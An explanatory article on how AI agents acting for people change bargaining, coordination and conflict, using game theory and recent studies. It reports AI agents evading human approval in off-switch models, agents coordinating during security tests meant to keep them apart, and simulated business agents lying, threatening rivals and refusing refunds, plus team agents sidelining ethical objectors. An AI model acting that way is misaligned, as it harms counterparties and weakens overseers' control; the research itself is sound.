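# How AI agents acting for people change bargaining, coordination and conflict

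## People, the agents that act for them, and the games those agents play

When a homeowner hires an estate agent, the agent makes many of the decisions and the owner lives with the result. People and organisations now delegate such work to software as well. A shopper lets an AI assistant choose and pay for a television, a retailer has a program haggle with its suppliers, and a petrol station lets an algorithm set its prices. The other parties to these dealings have their own interests and may be using programs too. Research on the subject looks at the joint result: how the gains are divided, whether a deal happens at all, whether a shared resource lasts and whether a dispute grows.

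Economists call a party who acts for someone else the agent, and the party they act for the principal. Here the agent is a program that makes decisions on the principal's behalf. When Walmart uses negotiating software, for example, Walmart is the principal and the software is the agent. An agent that acts without asking first, such as software that sends offers itself, is also a delegate. Software that only drafts offers for a manager to approve is an agent but not a delegate. Many recent agents are language-model agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

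The economics of principals and agents is mostly about control. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) explains that a principal can only partly watch and steer an agent, because no contract covers every case and the agent usually has information that the principal lacks. When two principals each have their own agent, another problem can arise between the two sides. Each agent can serve its own principal faithfully, and both principals can still end up worse off than they had to be.

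### Where agents already act

Large companies use agents most visibly in procurement, the buying of goods and services from suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as using AI to negotiate binding supplier contracts in volumes no human team could handle. Buyers tend to hand over authority in steps. Vladimir Keil, head of Lio, a start-up that sells procurement agents, described the usual steps in an October 2026 interview, reported in Chinese in 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first, a person approves every move in negotiations worth $10,000 or $20,000. As trust grows, customers let the software bargain alone over tens and then hundreds of thousands of dollars. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps human engineers involved throughout.

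Shopping is further behind. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a retail federation's finding that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI over the Black Friday weekend, but that can mean no more than asking for gift ideas. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 23% of adults would trust AI to handle a transaction. Sales through agents were also small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, roughly 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds it had processed over the same days a year earlier. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many agent-placed orders on its network of merchants as in the 2025 peak season, but that growth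 started from almost nothing.

Pricing software is older than language models and often much simpler. In 2017, large numbers of German petrol stations began to adopt programs that reset fuel prices using data on past prices, competitors and the weather.

### One bicycle, two agents

Suppose a seller would take at least $40 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. Each sends an agent to bargain. If the agents settle on a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 dollars and the buyer gains 70 − *p*. At $50 the seller gains $10 and the buyer $20; at $65 the seller gains $25 and the buyer $5. The two gains always add up to $30, which is the surplus, the value that the deal creates. The agents are bargaining over how to divide it.

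Game theorists would call this encounter a game, a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Haggling is a game because a demand of $65 succeeds only if the buyer's agent will go that high. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is not, since the rain does not respond to the decision.

A sale at any price from $40 to $70 is a Pareto improvement over no sale, meaning that it makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off. Raising the price from $50 to $55 is not a Pareto improvement, because the buyer pays the extra $5 the seller receives. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Here, that includes every price from $40 to $70 but not failure to agree.

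In this field, welfare measures how well the whole group does by its own objectives, usually as the average of the parties' payoffs. A sale at any price gives an average of $15, and no sale gives zero. A sale at $41 therefore scores the same as one at $69, even though the buyer pays $28 more in the second, so a finding of higher welfare doesn't show how the parties divided the money.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In a very simple form of bargaining, each agent names one price at the same moment, and the bicycle sells at the midpoint of the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both name $55, the seller's agent would lose the sale and its $15 gain by asking for more, and would get a lower price by asking for less. The same holds for the buyer's agent, with the directions reversed. So $55 is an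 equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so are $42 and $68. There are also bad equilibria in which no sale happens. If the seller's agent names $100 and the buyer's agent names $10, neither can rescue the sale alone without trading at a loss, and the possible $30 gain is lost. Equilibrium reasoning therefore narrows down what two sensible agents might do without picking one result, and agents with different habits can easily fail to make a deal.

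In the bicycle game both sides want a sale. Cooperation is harder in a social dilemma, where each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all do worse if none cooperates than if all do. Suppose two boat owners fish the same lake. If both limit their catch, each earns 3 a year. If only one overfishes, that owner earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both overfish, each earns 2. Each owner earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to overfish. Both limiting their catch would be a Pareto improvement on that outcome.

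### How delegation changes the outcome

The simplest reason an agent might get a different result than the person would is that it is better or worse at the job. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models from 12 laboratories 15 shopping tasks each, such as buying a laptop for a customer whose needs the model had to find out in conversation. The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Price explains some of the difference. EconoTimes' *Visa Finds Shopping Agents Complete Purchases in About 57% of Trials* (2026) reports that the five most expensive agents averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%. The tasks tested whether agents could find the right product and involved no opponent, so the scores are little evidence of how well agents haggle.

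Skill in haggling changes the combined welfare of buyer and seller only when it decides whether there is a sale. If a clever agent gets the buyer the bicycle for $48 where the buyer alone would have paid $55, the seller loses exactly the $7 that the buyer gains. Stocker and Lehr ask whose bots will be "the better bots", and whether the advantage of having them will set off a contest that favours those with more data, computing power and expertise. They leave the question open because they think nobody can reliably forecast the effects. What the parties spend on such a contest is largely lost to them as a pair.

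An agent may also misread what its principal wants. Wahba reports that many of the agents in Visa's test did not know what to ask, for instance whether a television had to work with a games console, and so bought the wrong product. In the bicycle case, the sale will fail if the seller's agent wrongly believes it cannot accept less than $60 and the buyer's agent wrongly believes it cannot pay more than $50. The principals may never learn that a sale would have given them $30 to share.

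An agent may also misread its user in ways that serve someone else. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests may steer an agent that supposedly works for its user. Meta, for example, has an incentive to steer users of Muse, its free personal assistant, toward buying things. Muse can shop, among other tasks, and Landymore notes that Meta hopes to cover the running costs with fees on the purchases its agents make. Meta therefore earns money when a purchase goes through, though the user is sometimes better off buying nothing. This incentive alone is far from evidence that Muse oversells.

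Binding an agent in advance works differently, by changing what the other side does. OpenAI's Wallet, a payment service introduced in November 2026, lets customers set limits on an agent's payments. If the seller doesn't know the limit, it does little more than protect the buyer from overspending. But if the seller knows and believes that the buyer's agent cannot go above $45, it must choose between $45 and no sale, and $45 is better. A binding limit on later choices, made so that others adapt to it, is called a commitment, and choosing or instructing an agent for that purpose is called strategic delegation. The danger is that both sides may do this, since a seller's agent that cannot go below $65 will never sell to a buyer's agent that cannot go above $45.

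AI agents also make it practical to bargain over smaller purchases. Companies used not to bother bargaining over purchases below $50,000, Keil says in the interview that 鲍 reported, because nobody had the time. Keil has a product to sell, but the mechanism is simple enough to believe. It is harder to say whether the extra bargaining creates any value. If it leads to deals that nobody would otherwise have attempted, there is new surplus. If it knocks 5% off a bill that the firm would have paid anyway, the saving is only a transfer from the supplier to the firm, and both sides have had the expense of bargaining. Stocker and Lehr see a possible shift across whole markets, from a common price set by many buyers and sellers to a separate negotiation for each sale, which can fail and in which bargaining power matters more.

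Lastly, many people may use the same model. Human buyers haggle in different ways, but copies of one agent may all open with the same low offer or all go after the same bicycle. A mistake that would have affected one person then affects everyone at once. One advantage is that systems built from the same base model may find it easier to predict one another. Some decision theorists argue that an agent in a social dilemma should cooperate with a near-copy of itself, because the copy will probably make the same choice.

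### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wanted them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to reach it. Agents have the same goal if they have identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. Two rivals for one prize do not, since each prefers a different winner. Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination using traffic rules. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Each rule works well enough where everybody follows it, and both drivers had the goal of clearing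 the road. In 40 simulated scenes, models without this training failed to clear the road twice, while the specialised pair failed 31 times. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as systems get better at communicating, although some decisions leave no time to talk.

They do not expect the same of conflict, which arises when agents have different goals that partly overlap. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome in such a setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier. This includes wars, but also a bicycle going unsold because both agents held out for too much. Their everyday example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The assistant does what its user wants, but if all diners had one, restaurants would fill up with bookings that nobody meant to keep, and diners as a group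 would be worse off. The tedium of booking by phone used to keep this social dilemma in check.

In collusion, by contrast, the agents cooperate at outsiders' expense. If several people were selling bicycles and their agents all held out for $68, the sellers would profit and the buyers would face a supracompetitive price, one above the level that competition would produce. Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol stations. In markets with two competing stations, the adoption of pricing algorithms raised the margin over wholesale prices by 28%, which they read as a strong sign that the programs had learned to collude. They infer this from the margins alone, which don't show whether there was an agreement. With software there may be no agreement to find, since a program can arrive at high prices because they are profitable, without its owner intending it.

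Researchers have several kinds of evidence on how often agents fail in these ways, and each kind suits different questions. They can use theory to work out what follows if the parties reason as assumed. Laboratory experiments, simulations and war games can show what people or models do when a researcher changes one condition at a time, but the settings are necessarily artificial. Trials with real goods and records of deployed software show what happened when real money was at stake, but the records in particular often leave the cause unclear.

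## How research on many agents differs from the study of one AI and one user

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what the people responsible for them want. Most of it studies one system and one user. In a typical experiment, researchers give a model a task, perhaps with a chance to cheat or to avoid being switched off, and score what it does. Visa's shopping test took this form, with one agent, one customer and a pass or fail for each purchase. Research on many agents involves at least two principals, each with their own agent, and scores what happens to all of them.

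This changes what counts as success. In the earlier example, the used bicycle is worth $40 to the seller and $70 to the buyer. Suppose the seller's agent always demands $68, gets it half the time and loses the sale otherwise. The seller gains $14 on average. With an agent that always settled at $55, the seller would gain $15, so a test that measured only the seller's gain would rate the two agents about equal. But the hard bargainer leaves the buyer an average gain of $1, compared with $15 under the other agent. Welfare, the average of the buyer's and seller's gains, is therefore $7.50 instead of $15.

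The other side in a negotiation may also adapt to the agent. A coding problem stays the same however often a model attempts it, so a researcher can report the score as a fact about the model, but a bargaining score also depends on the opponent. If buyers learn that a selling agent always drops its price from $68 to $50 after a third refusal, they will refuse three times, and the agent's old results will no longer predict its new ones.

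When a single agent fails, researchers look for a fault in the agent itself, such as the wrong goal or a lack of skill. Examining agents one at a time reveals nothing to fix when two faithful and skilful agents fail together, because the cause is their situation. They may, for instance, have no way to make binding promises to each other.

Developers still test mostly single agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) examined the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Apart from some basic checks on one Claude model, the only test in them with several agents was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI-run vending machine businesses compete.

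### One set of actions, two sets of payoffs

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) puts failures of control and failures of cooperation into one model. A problem of control arises when an agent doesn't act as its principal, the person it acts for, would like. A problem of cooperation arises between the agents. In a delegation game, each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. Every combination of their actions produces payoffs for the agents, which make up the agent game, and payoffs for the principals, which make up the principal game.

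Sourbut and colleagues give an example of two self-driving cars, each with one passenger, that can take route A, the autobahn, or route B, along the beach. Route A is worth 6 and route B is worth 2, but congestion takes off 3 if both cars choose A and 2 if both choose B. In the original example, the passengers' tastes differ somewhat from the cars'. This version gives each passenger the same payoffs as their car, so there is no control problem. In each cell below, the first car's payoff comes first.

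| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the second car takes route A, the first car gets 3 by taking A and 2 by taking B. If the second car takes B, the first gets 6 by taking A and nothing by taking B. Route A is better either way, and the same is true for the second car. Both therefore take A, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and average welfare is 3. Each car made the best choice for its passenger, given what the other did, but average welfare is a quarter lower than the 4 they would have reached by taking different routes.

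A fixed split would not be a Pareto improvement, since the passenger on the beach road would get 2 instead of 3. But if the cars tossed a coin each morning to decide which one took the autobahn, each passenger would average 4. Both passengers would prefer that to the daily traffic jam, but neither car can arrange it alone.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues split both control and cooperation into alignment (how closely preferences match) and capability (how well the agents pursue what they prefer). Each of the four resulting measures runs from 0 to 1.

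Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with those of its own principal. Payoff numbers have no natural unit, and a passenger who rates the outcomes 60 and 20 has the same preferences as one who rates them 6 and 2. The numbers therefore need standardising first. One subtracts a middle value from each payoff and divides by the size of what remains, which serves as a measure of how strong the preferences are. If *u* stands for the agent's standardised payoffs over all outcomes and *v* for the principal's, then

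IA = 1 − ½ ‖*u* − *v*‖

where the double bars mean the distance between the two lists of numbers. Identical preferences are at distance 0 and score 1. Exactly opposite preferences are at distance 2 and score 0. In the simplified example both cars score 1. In the original version the first passenger would most like to have the beach road to themselves while the car prefers the autobahn, and the score is only ⅓.

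Individual capability is about how well an agent pursues its own preferences, whatever they are. Holding the other agents' behaviour fixed, one takes the worst and the best payoff the agent could get and asks how far up that range it comes:

IC = (payoff achieved − worst available) / (best available − worst available)

If the other car is on A, the range runs from 2 to 3. A car that takes A nine times out of ten averages 2.9 and scores 0.9.

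Collective alignment is about how closely the agents' preferences match one another. The method is to imagine one more agent that wants only the highest total for the group, and to measure how far each real agent is from it:

CA = 1 − Σ (*aᵢ* / *a*) ‖*g* − *uᵢ*‖

Here *g* is the imaginary agent's standardised payoffs, *aᵢ* is the strength of agent *i*'s preferences, and *a* is the sum of those strengths, so an agent with more at stake counts for more. The cars' payoffs are standardised by subtracting 3 from each and dividing by 3. If the outcomes are listed in the order both cars take A, only the first takes A, only the second takes A, and both take B, the first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, and the second car's become 0, −⅓, 1 and −1. The imaginary agent's payoffs are the average of the two cars', or 0, ⅓, ⅓ and −1. If distance means the largest gap in any single outcome, as it does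 in the paper's worked example, each car is ⅔ away from the imaginary agent, and collective alignment is ⅓.

Collective capability measures how far the agents overcome their differences. Let *W* be the highest welfare that any outcome offers, *E* the lowest welfare in any Nash equilibrium, and *F* the lowest welfare the agents might reach when they also make their usual individual mistakes. The agents have collective capability CC if they are sure to reach at least

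*F* + CC × (*W* − *E*)

For two cars that make no mistakes, *F* and *E* are both 3 and *W* is 4. If they always jam the autobahn, their collective capability is 0. If they split up every other day, they average 3.5 and score ½. The score is the same whether they do this through promises, a traffic authority or anything else.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are logically independent, meaning that with any three fixed, there is a game in which the fourth takes any given value. We therefore can't infer from a score of 1 for individual alignment whether the agents can work together.

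### How much can go missing

The two passengers lose a quarter of their possible welfare, but Lemma 2 of the paper shows that the loss can be almost total even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and plays perfectly. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two parties each get 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Each party always gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the other does, so two faithful agents both refuse, and their principals get 1 each instead of 99. The same argument works if the 1 and 99 are replaced by figures as close to 0 and 100 as one likes.

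Agents with nearly the same preferences can still reach bad outcomes. The paper illustrates this with the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum, say between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower sum, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. If both name 100, each gets 100. But naming 99 against 100 brings 101, naming 98 against 99 brings 100, and the undercutting continues down to 2. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they nearly agree about which outcomes are good. As the range of sums grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1. People who play this game in person often name high sums, so the result applies to a particular kind of flawless player, and players who are somewhat clumsier or more trusting may do better.

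Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best average available to them. In simplified notation,

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *pᵢ*(1 − IA*ᵢ*) + *r* [(*E* − *F*) + (1 − CC)(*W* − *E*)] + *R*

The first term covers misalignment between principals and their own agents. In this term, *pᵢ* is the strength of a principal's preferences, *n* is the number of principals and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. Inside the square brackets, *E* − *F* is the damage that individual mistakes can do, and the rest is what the agents lose by failing to cooperate. The factor *r* converts the agents' units of payoff into the principals', and *R* corrects for cases where different pairs would need different conversion rates. For the two cars, the misalignment term is 0, individual mistakes do no damage, the agents lose 4 − 3 by failing to cooperate,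 and no conversion is needed. The ceiling is therefore 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

A small mistake by an agent acting alone usually causes a small loss, but small mistakes can do much more damage when several agents interact. Sourbut and colleagues show that in some games, perfect players reach the ideal outcome, but even slightly imperfect players can settle on one close to the worst.

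The theory treats collective alignment (CA) separately because it limits what even the best cooperation could achieve. Each car would most like to be alone on the autobahn, and if both could have that at once, the average would be 6. The best possible average is only 4. Another result limits this gap to at most a multiple of 1 − CA, which is exactly 2 with the numbers for the cars. Greater skill cannot close the gap, because two cars cannot each have the same road to themselves, but a second autobahn would.

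If agents score perfectly on individual alignment and both kinds of capability, they reach the highest welfare by their own payoffs, but for the principals the outcome is only certain to be on the Pareto frontier. Suppose the second passenger is rushing to hospital, so that every payoff counts three times as much. That passenger still ranks the outcomes in the same order, so the car is still perfectly aligned with its passenger. By the cars' payoffs, both ways of splitting up average 4. For the passengers, sending the first car down the autobahn gives 6 and 6, an average of 6, while sending the second gives 2 and 18, an average of 10. The cars' own payoffs give them no reason to prefer the second option. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the agents would maximise the principals' welfare if the relative strengths of the agents' preferences matched those of the principals'. Someone would have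 to decide how much weight to give each principal's wishes, which Sourbut and colleagues describe as a question of fairness.

To check the theory, they generated games with random payoffs, using 25 games of about ten outcomes each for every setting. They varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment made more difference than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became less precise. These tests confirm the mathematics but don't estimate how much real users lose, because real bargains do not have random payoffs.

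Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. If two cars take the autobahn every day, an observer who knows the payoffs can tell how far their preferences match, but not whether they could have split up if they had tried. To learn both how well real agents do alone and how well they cooperate, researchers need to observe them in both settings.

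### When safe agents make an unsafe group

Safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, that is, willing to let people correct them or shut them down. Like welfare, corrigibility can fail to carry over from one agent to many. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether a group of corrigible agents is corrigible too.

They start from a single-agent model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The agent is considering an action without knowing how much a person would like it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 3 on average, because the person allows the good action and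 stops the bad one. An uncertain agent therefore has a reason to wait even if nobody trained it to be obedient.

But people make mistakes, and an agent that is confident enough will do better by ignoring their judgment. Agrawal and colleagues calculate the threshold for an agent whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The agent waits for the person as long as *μ* lies between −*σ*²/(2*β*) and *σ*²/(2*β*), where *β* measures how error-prone the person is. With *σ* and *β* both set to 1, it waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

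They then add a second agent with its own action. If the two actions together are worth exactly the sum of their separate values, corrigibility carries over, and this holds for any number of agents. Small departures from that sum are enough to make corrigibility fail. Suppose an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4, so that it would wait if it were alone, and the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15. If the other agent is going ahead, this agent's action adds an expected 0.55, which is above the threshold for acting without approval, so it acts. The agents stop waiting even though they and the person all receive the same payoff and so have no reason to compete.

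Rivalry gives AI systems another reason to stop waiting for human approval. In a separate illustration, two countries have AI systems that respond to a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act immediately, each gets 3. If only one acts immediately, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were switched off. When both are running, waiting is the best reply to waiting and acting is the best reply to acting, so there are two equilibria. Fear that the other will act can lead both to act, which leaves each country with 3 instead of 6.

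Agrawal and colleagues chose these payoffs to make the point, and they count a group as incorrigible if even one equilibrium has an agent that would rather not wait. Their result shows that testing agents one at a time cannot rule out trouble, which is a much weaker claim than that trouble is likely. In the cable example, both countries want the same equilibrium, so they might only need a reliable way to show each other that their systems are waiting. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, an earlier paper by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), models a harder case in which one agent defends and another attacks. It derives what the defender must believe about the game and the person's judgement to keep asking for supervision.

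Experiments with teams of language-model agents also provide evidence. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals in situations where real companies had got into trouble with American regulators, and two asked for software. An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, defined as following principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

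One client in the study by Shen and colleagues was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory, and suggested financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of copies of the same model proposed finding customers in poor districts and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

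Some of the gap comes from single agents refusing more often, since a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. But about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

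The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the work, so agents assigned only to search the web or project revenue never saw the whole plan. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored these agents and left them off later messages, so agents with no objection produced the final proposal. In the software teams, agents assigned to review a colleague's work tended to run the existing tests and approve it.

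The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost vanished on one software task, a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It did not shrink on the other software task, a news recommender. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. All of these models are now out of date. The teams also worked for one client towards one goal, so the study is evidence that agents can behave less ethically when they divide up a job, but not evidence about how agents with rival principals would treat each other.

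Outside such experiments, Anderson describes incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI and, separately, from Anthropic coordinated with one another during security tests that should have kept them apart. It is still unclear how much being in a group contributed to this behavior, because the agents that joined in may already have been misbehaving on their own.

### Would aligned agents solve the rest themselves?

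Few researchers dispute that aligned agents can fail together in a model. Researchers disagree about whether sufficiently capable agents would do so in practice, and therefore about what to work on first.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or system is the cause. "Agent-agnostic processes" are processes, such as an arms race, that carry on in much the same way whoever fills the roles. In one story, companies hand their management over to AI. As Critch later explained it, each board of directors at first meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that its decisions still match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so once competitors drop theirs, the board does the same. Every board would prefer that all of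 them kept the meetings, but a company that was the only one to keep them would fall behind. Over the years, the companies devote more and more of their resources to production and less to anything that people value.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the systems in this story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. A chief executive that keeps the board happy from day to day while moving further from what the directors want is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. An aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading and look for a way out, because the outcome would be disastrous for every company's owners. Christiano also doubted that competition is strong enough to force this outcome. He estimated that if one party reinvests 95% of its income while everyone else reinvests 99%, its share of the world falls by about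 half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little by comparison.

Others on Christiano's side of the argument added that a few governments have the power to stop such a race and strong reasons to do so, and that honest AI advisers would warn them well in advance. Many on this side have also thought that aligned systems could do the research on cooperation themselves, probably better than people can now.

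Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A system that is very slightly off in each decision can be far off after a million of them, and competition rewards whoever tolerates slightly more error for slightly more speed. Companies can't always solve this by bargaining, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Critch personally estimated the chance of extinction through this kind of race at 10% or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. Critch had lowered both estimates over the preceding years.

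The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* also argues that aligning powerful AI systems is not enough to prevent a catastrophic breakdown in bargaining between them, and that people cannot safely leave the problem to the systems. It argues that developers are better placed to solve it, for example by building separate systems that are compatible enough to avoid damaging conflict.

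Much of the disagreement is about what the delegation model calls collective capability. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, but claimed that very capable systems would be, or would at least see the danger coming and warn their users. Lemma 2 does not refute this, because its agents have no means of making a deal. Sourbut and colleagues themselves remark that agents with better cooperative abilities would not face a true prisoner's dilemma, because they would have found a way to change the game.

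Christiano's position is weakest on timing. Suppose two governments hand military decisions to systems that mean well but bargain badly. Each system threatens the other in good faith and expects it to back down, and fighting starts before anyone can step in. The reply to a scenario of this kind was that nobody would hand irreversible decisions to systems too incompetent to predict such an outcome. That may well be true of nuclear weapons, but it is harder to believe of purchasing, pricing and scheduling, where companies already delegate to agents of very uneven skill. Whatever later systems may be able to do, these agents are making deals now, and researchers can measure how well they cooperate.

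### Loyalty to the user and regard for others

Even a perfectly aligned agent needs some policy towards the people it does not work for. This need is partly obscured because an agent often works for several parties at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, the operator and the end user as parties with a claim on its behaviour, but not the buyer who faces a seller's agent. It treats the ranking of the listed parties' interests as a governance choice that no technique can settle.

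Simulations suggest that an agent told to maximise one party's profit may treat everyone else badly. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that Harvard Business School researchers asked agents to run a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximise its profits. The agents showed a "broad pattern" of misconduct that included lying, concealment and collusion. Training can apparently make this worse. According to Anderson, Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic had trained them on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic removed that training from a later model, Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

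One remedy would be for an agent to give the other party's interests some weight. Suppose each of the two cars counts the other passenger's payoff at half the value of its own passenger's. If the other car is on the autobahn, joining it is now worth 3 plus half of 3, or 4.5, while the beach road is worth 2 plus half of 6, or 5. The car therefore takes the beach road, as it would with any weight above one third. Average welfare can now reach 4, but the cars have to settle which of them takes the beach road, because if both do, both passengers get nothing.

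Passengers also do better with a selfish car, one that serves only its own passenger, whatever car the other passenger has. When a considerate car meets a selfish one, it always gives way, and its passenger gets 2 while the other gets 6. If two considerate cars take turns, their passengers average 4, and if two selfish cars meet, their passengers get 3 each. The choice of car is therefore itself a social dilemma. Customers choosing on their own would probably not pick considerate cars, and a developer that made its cars considerate would risk losing customers to one that did not.

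Agents have reasons besides competition to be loyal to their users. A user who pays for an agent presumably expects it to be on their side, and an agent that quietly gave away some of the user's money would be hard to trust or hold to account. An agent that weighed both parties' interests would also need to know how much each outcome mattered to the other side, which people have an incentive to misrepresent. The passenger on the way to hospital has a good claim to the autobahn, but other passengers could gain by falsely claiming the same emergency.

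People who act for others are usually loyal to them within limits such as honesty. An estate agent tries to get the seller a good price and is not expected to feel sorry for the buyer, but may not lie about the state of the roof. An AI agent could work in the same way. Honesty alone would not help the two cars, since each could truthfully announce that it was taking the autobahn, but keeping promises would. If both cars agree to toss a coin and abide by the result, each passenger can expect 4 instead of 3, without either car having to care about the other's passenger.

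The car that loses the toss could still get its passenger 3 by breaking the agreement, but only 2 by keeping it, so an agent that did the best for its user at every moment would break it. The other car's agent would foresee this and never agree. A user who thought ahead would therefore want an agent that keeps its word even when breaking it would get the user more, provided others could tell that it would do so. Keeping promises benefits the parties to them, but it can harm other people. If the agents of two shops kept a promise not to cut prices, the shops would benefit and their customers would pay more.

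## Theory: choosing an agent in order to commit

An agent that keeps its promises makes agreements possible, but one that cannot make concessions can also help by getting them from the other side. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength", because a negotiator who cannot give way leaves the other party to do it.

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to get it for $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is the limit does the buyer little good, since the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must hand over $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth. The buyer's limit really is $16,000 now, and once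 the seller has seen the bet, the seller's best choice is to accept that price.

A buyer can commit to a maximum price by using an agent instead of a bet. In Schelling's example, a company's directors authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the directors cannot meet again for several months. The limit is credible because the seller can see the instructions and nobody can change them in time. A principal can also choose an agent whose incentives differ from their own. A driver might settle a claim to stay out of court, but the driver's insurance company has to protect its reputation in later claims, so its threat to go to court is more believable.

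In the bicycle sale, the seller would take as little as $40 and the buyer would pay up to $70. Suppose two agents free to bargain would settle on $55, so each side gains $15. Either side can instead send a rigid agent whose limit is known to the other side. The buyer's rigid agent cannot go above $45, and the seller's cannot go below $65. The buyer's gain comes first in each cell below.

| | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent cannot go below $65 |
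|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is flexible** | 15, 15 | 5, 25 |
| **Buyer's agent cannot go above $45** | 25, 5 | 0, 0 |

A side that expects to meet a rigid agent does better with a flexible one, because $5 is better than nothing. Two Nash equilibria therefore have exactly one rigid agent, and each side prefers the one in which that agent is its own. In a third equilibrium, each side sends a rigid agent with a probability of two thirds. A rigid agent gains $25 a third of the time against this opponent and nothing otherwise, while a flexible one gains $15 a third of the time and $5 otherwise. Both average $8.33, so neither side has a reason to change. The bicycle goes unsold in four cases out of nine, and each side gets little more than half of what it would get if nobody could commit.

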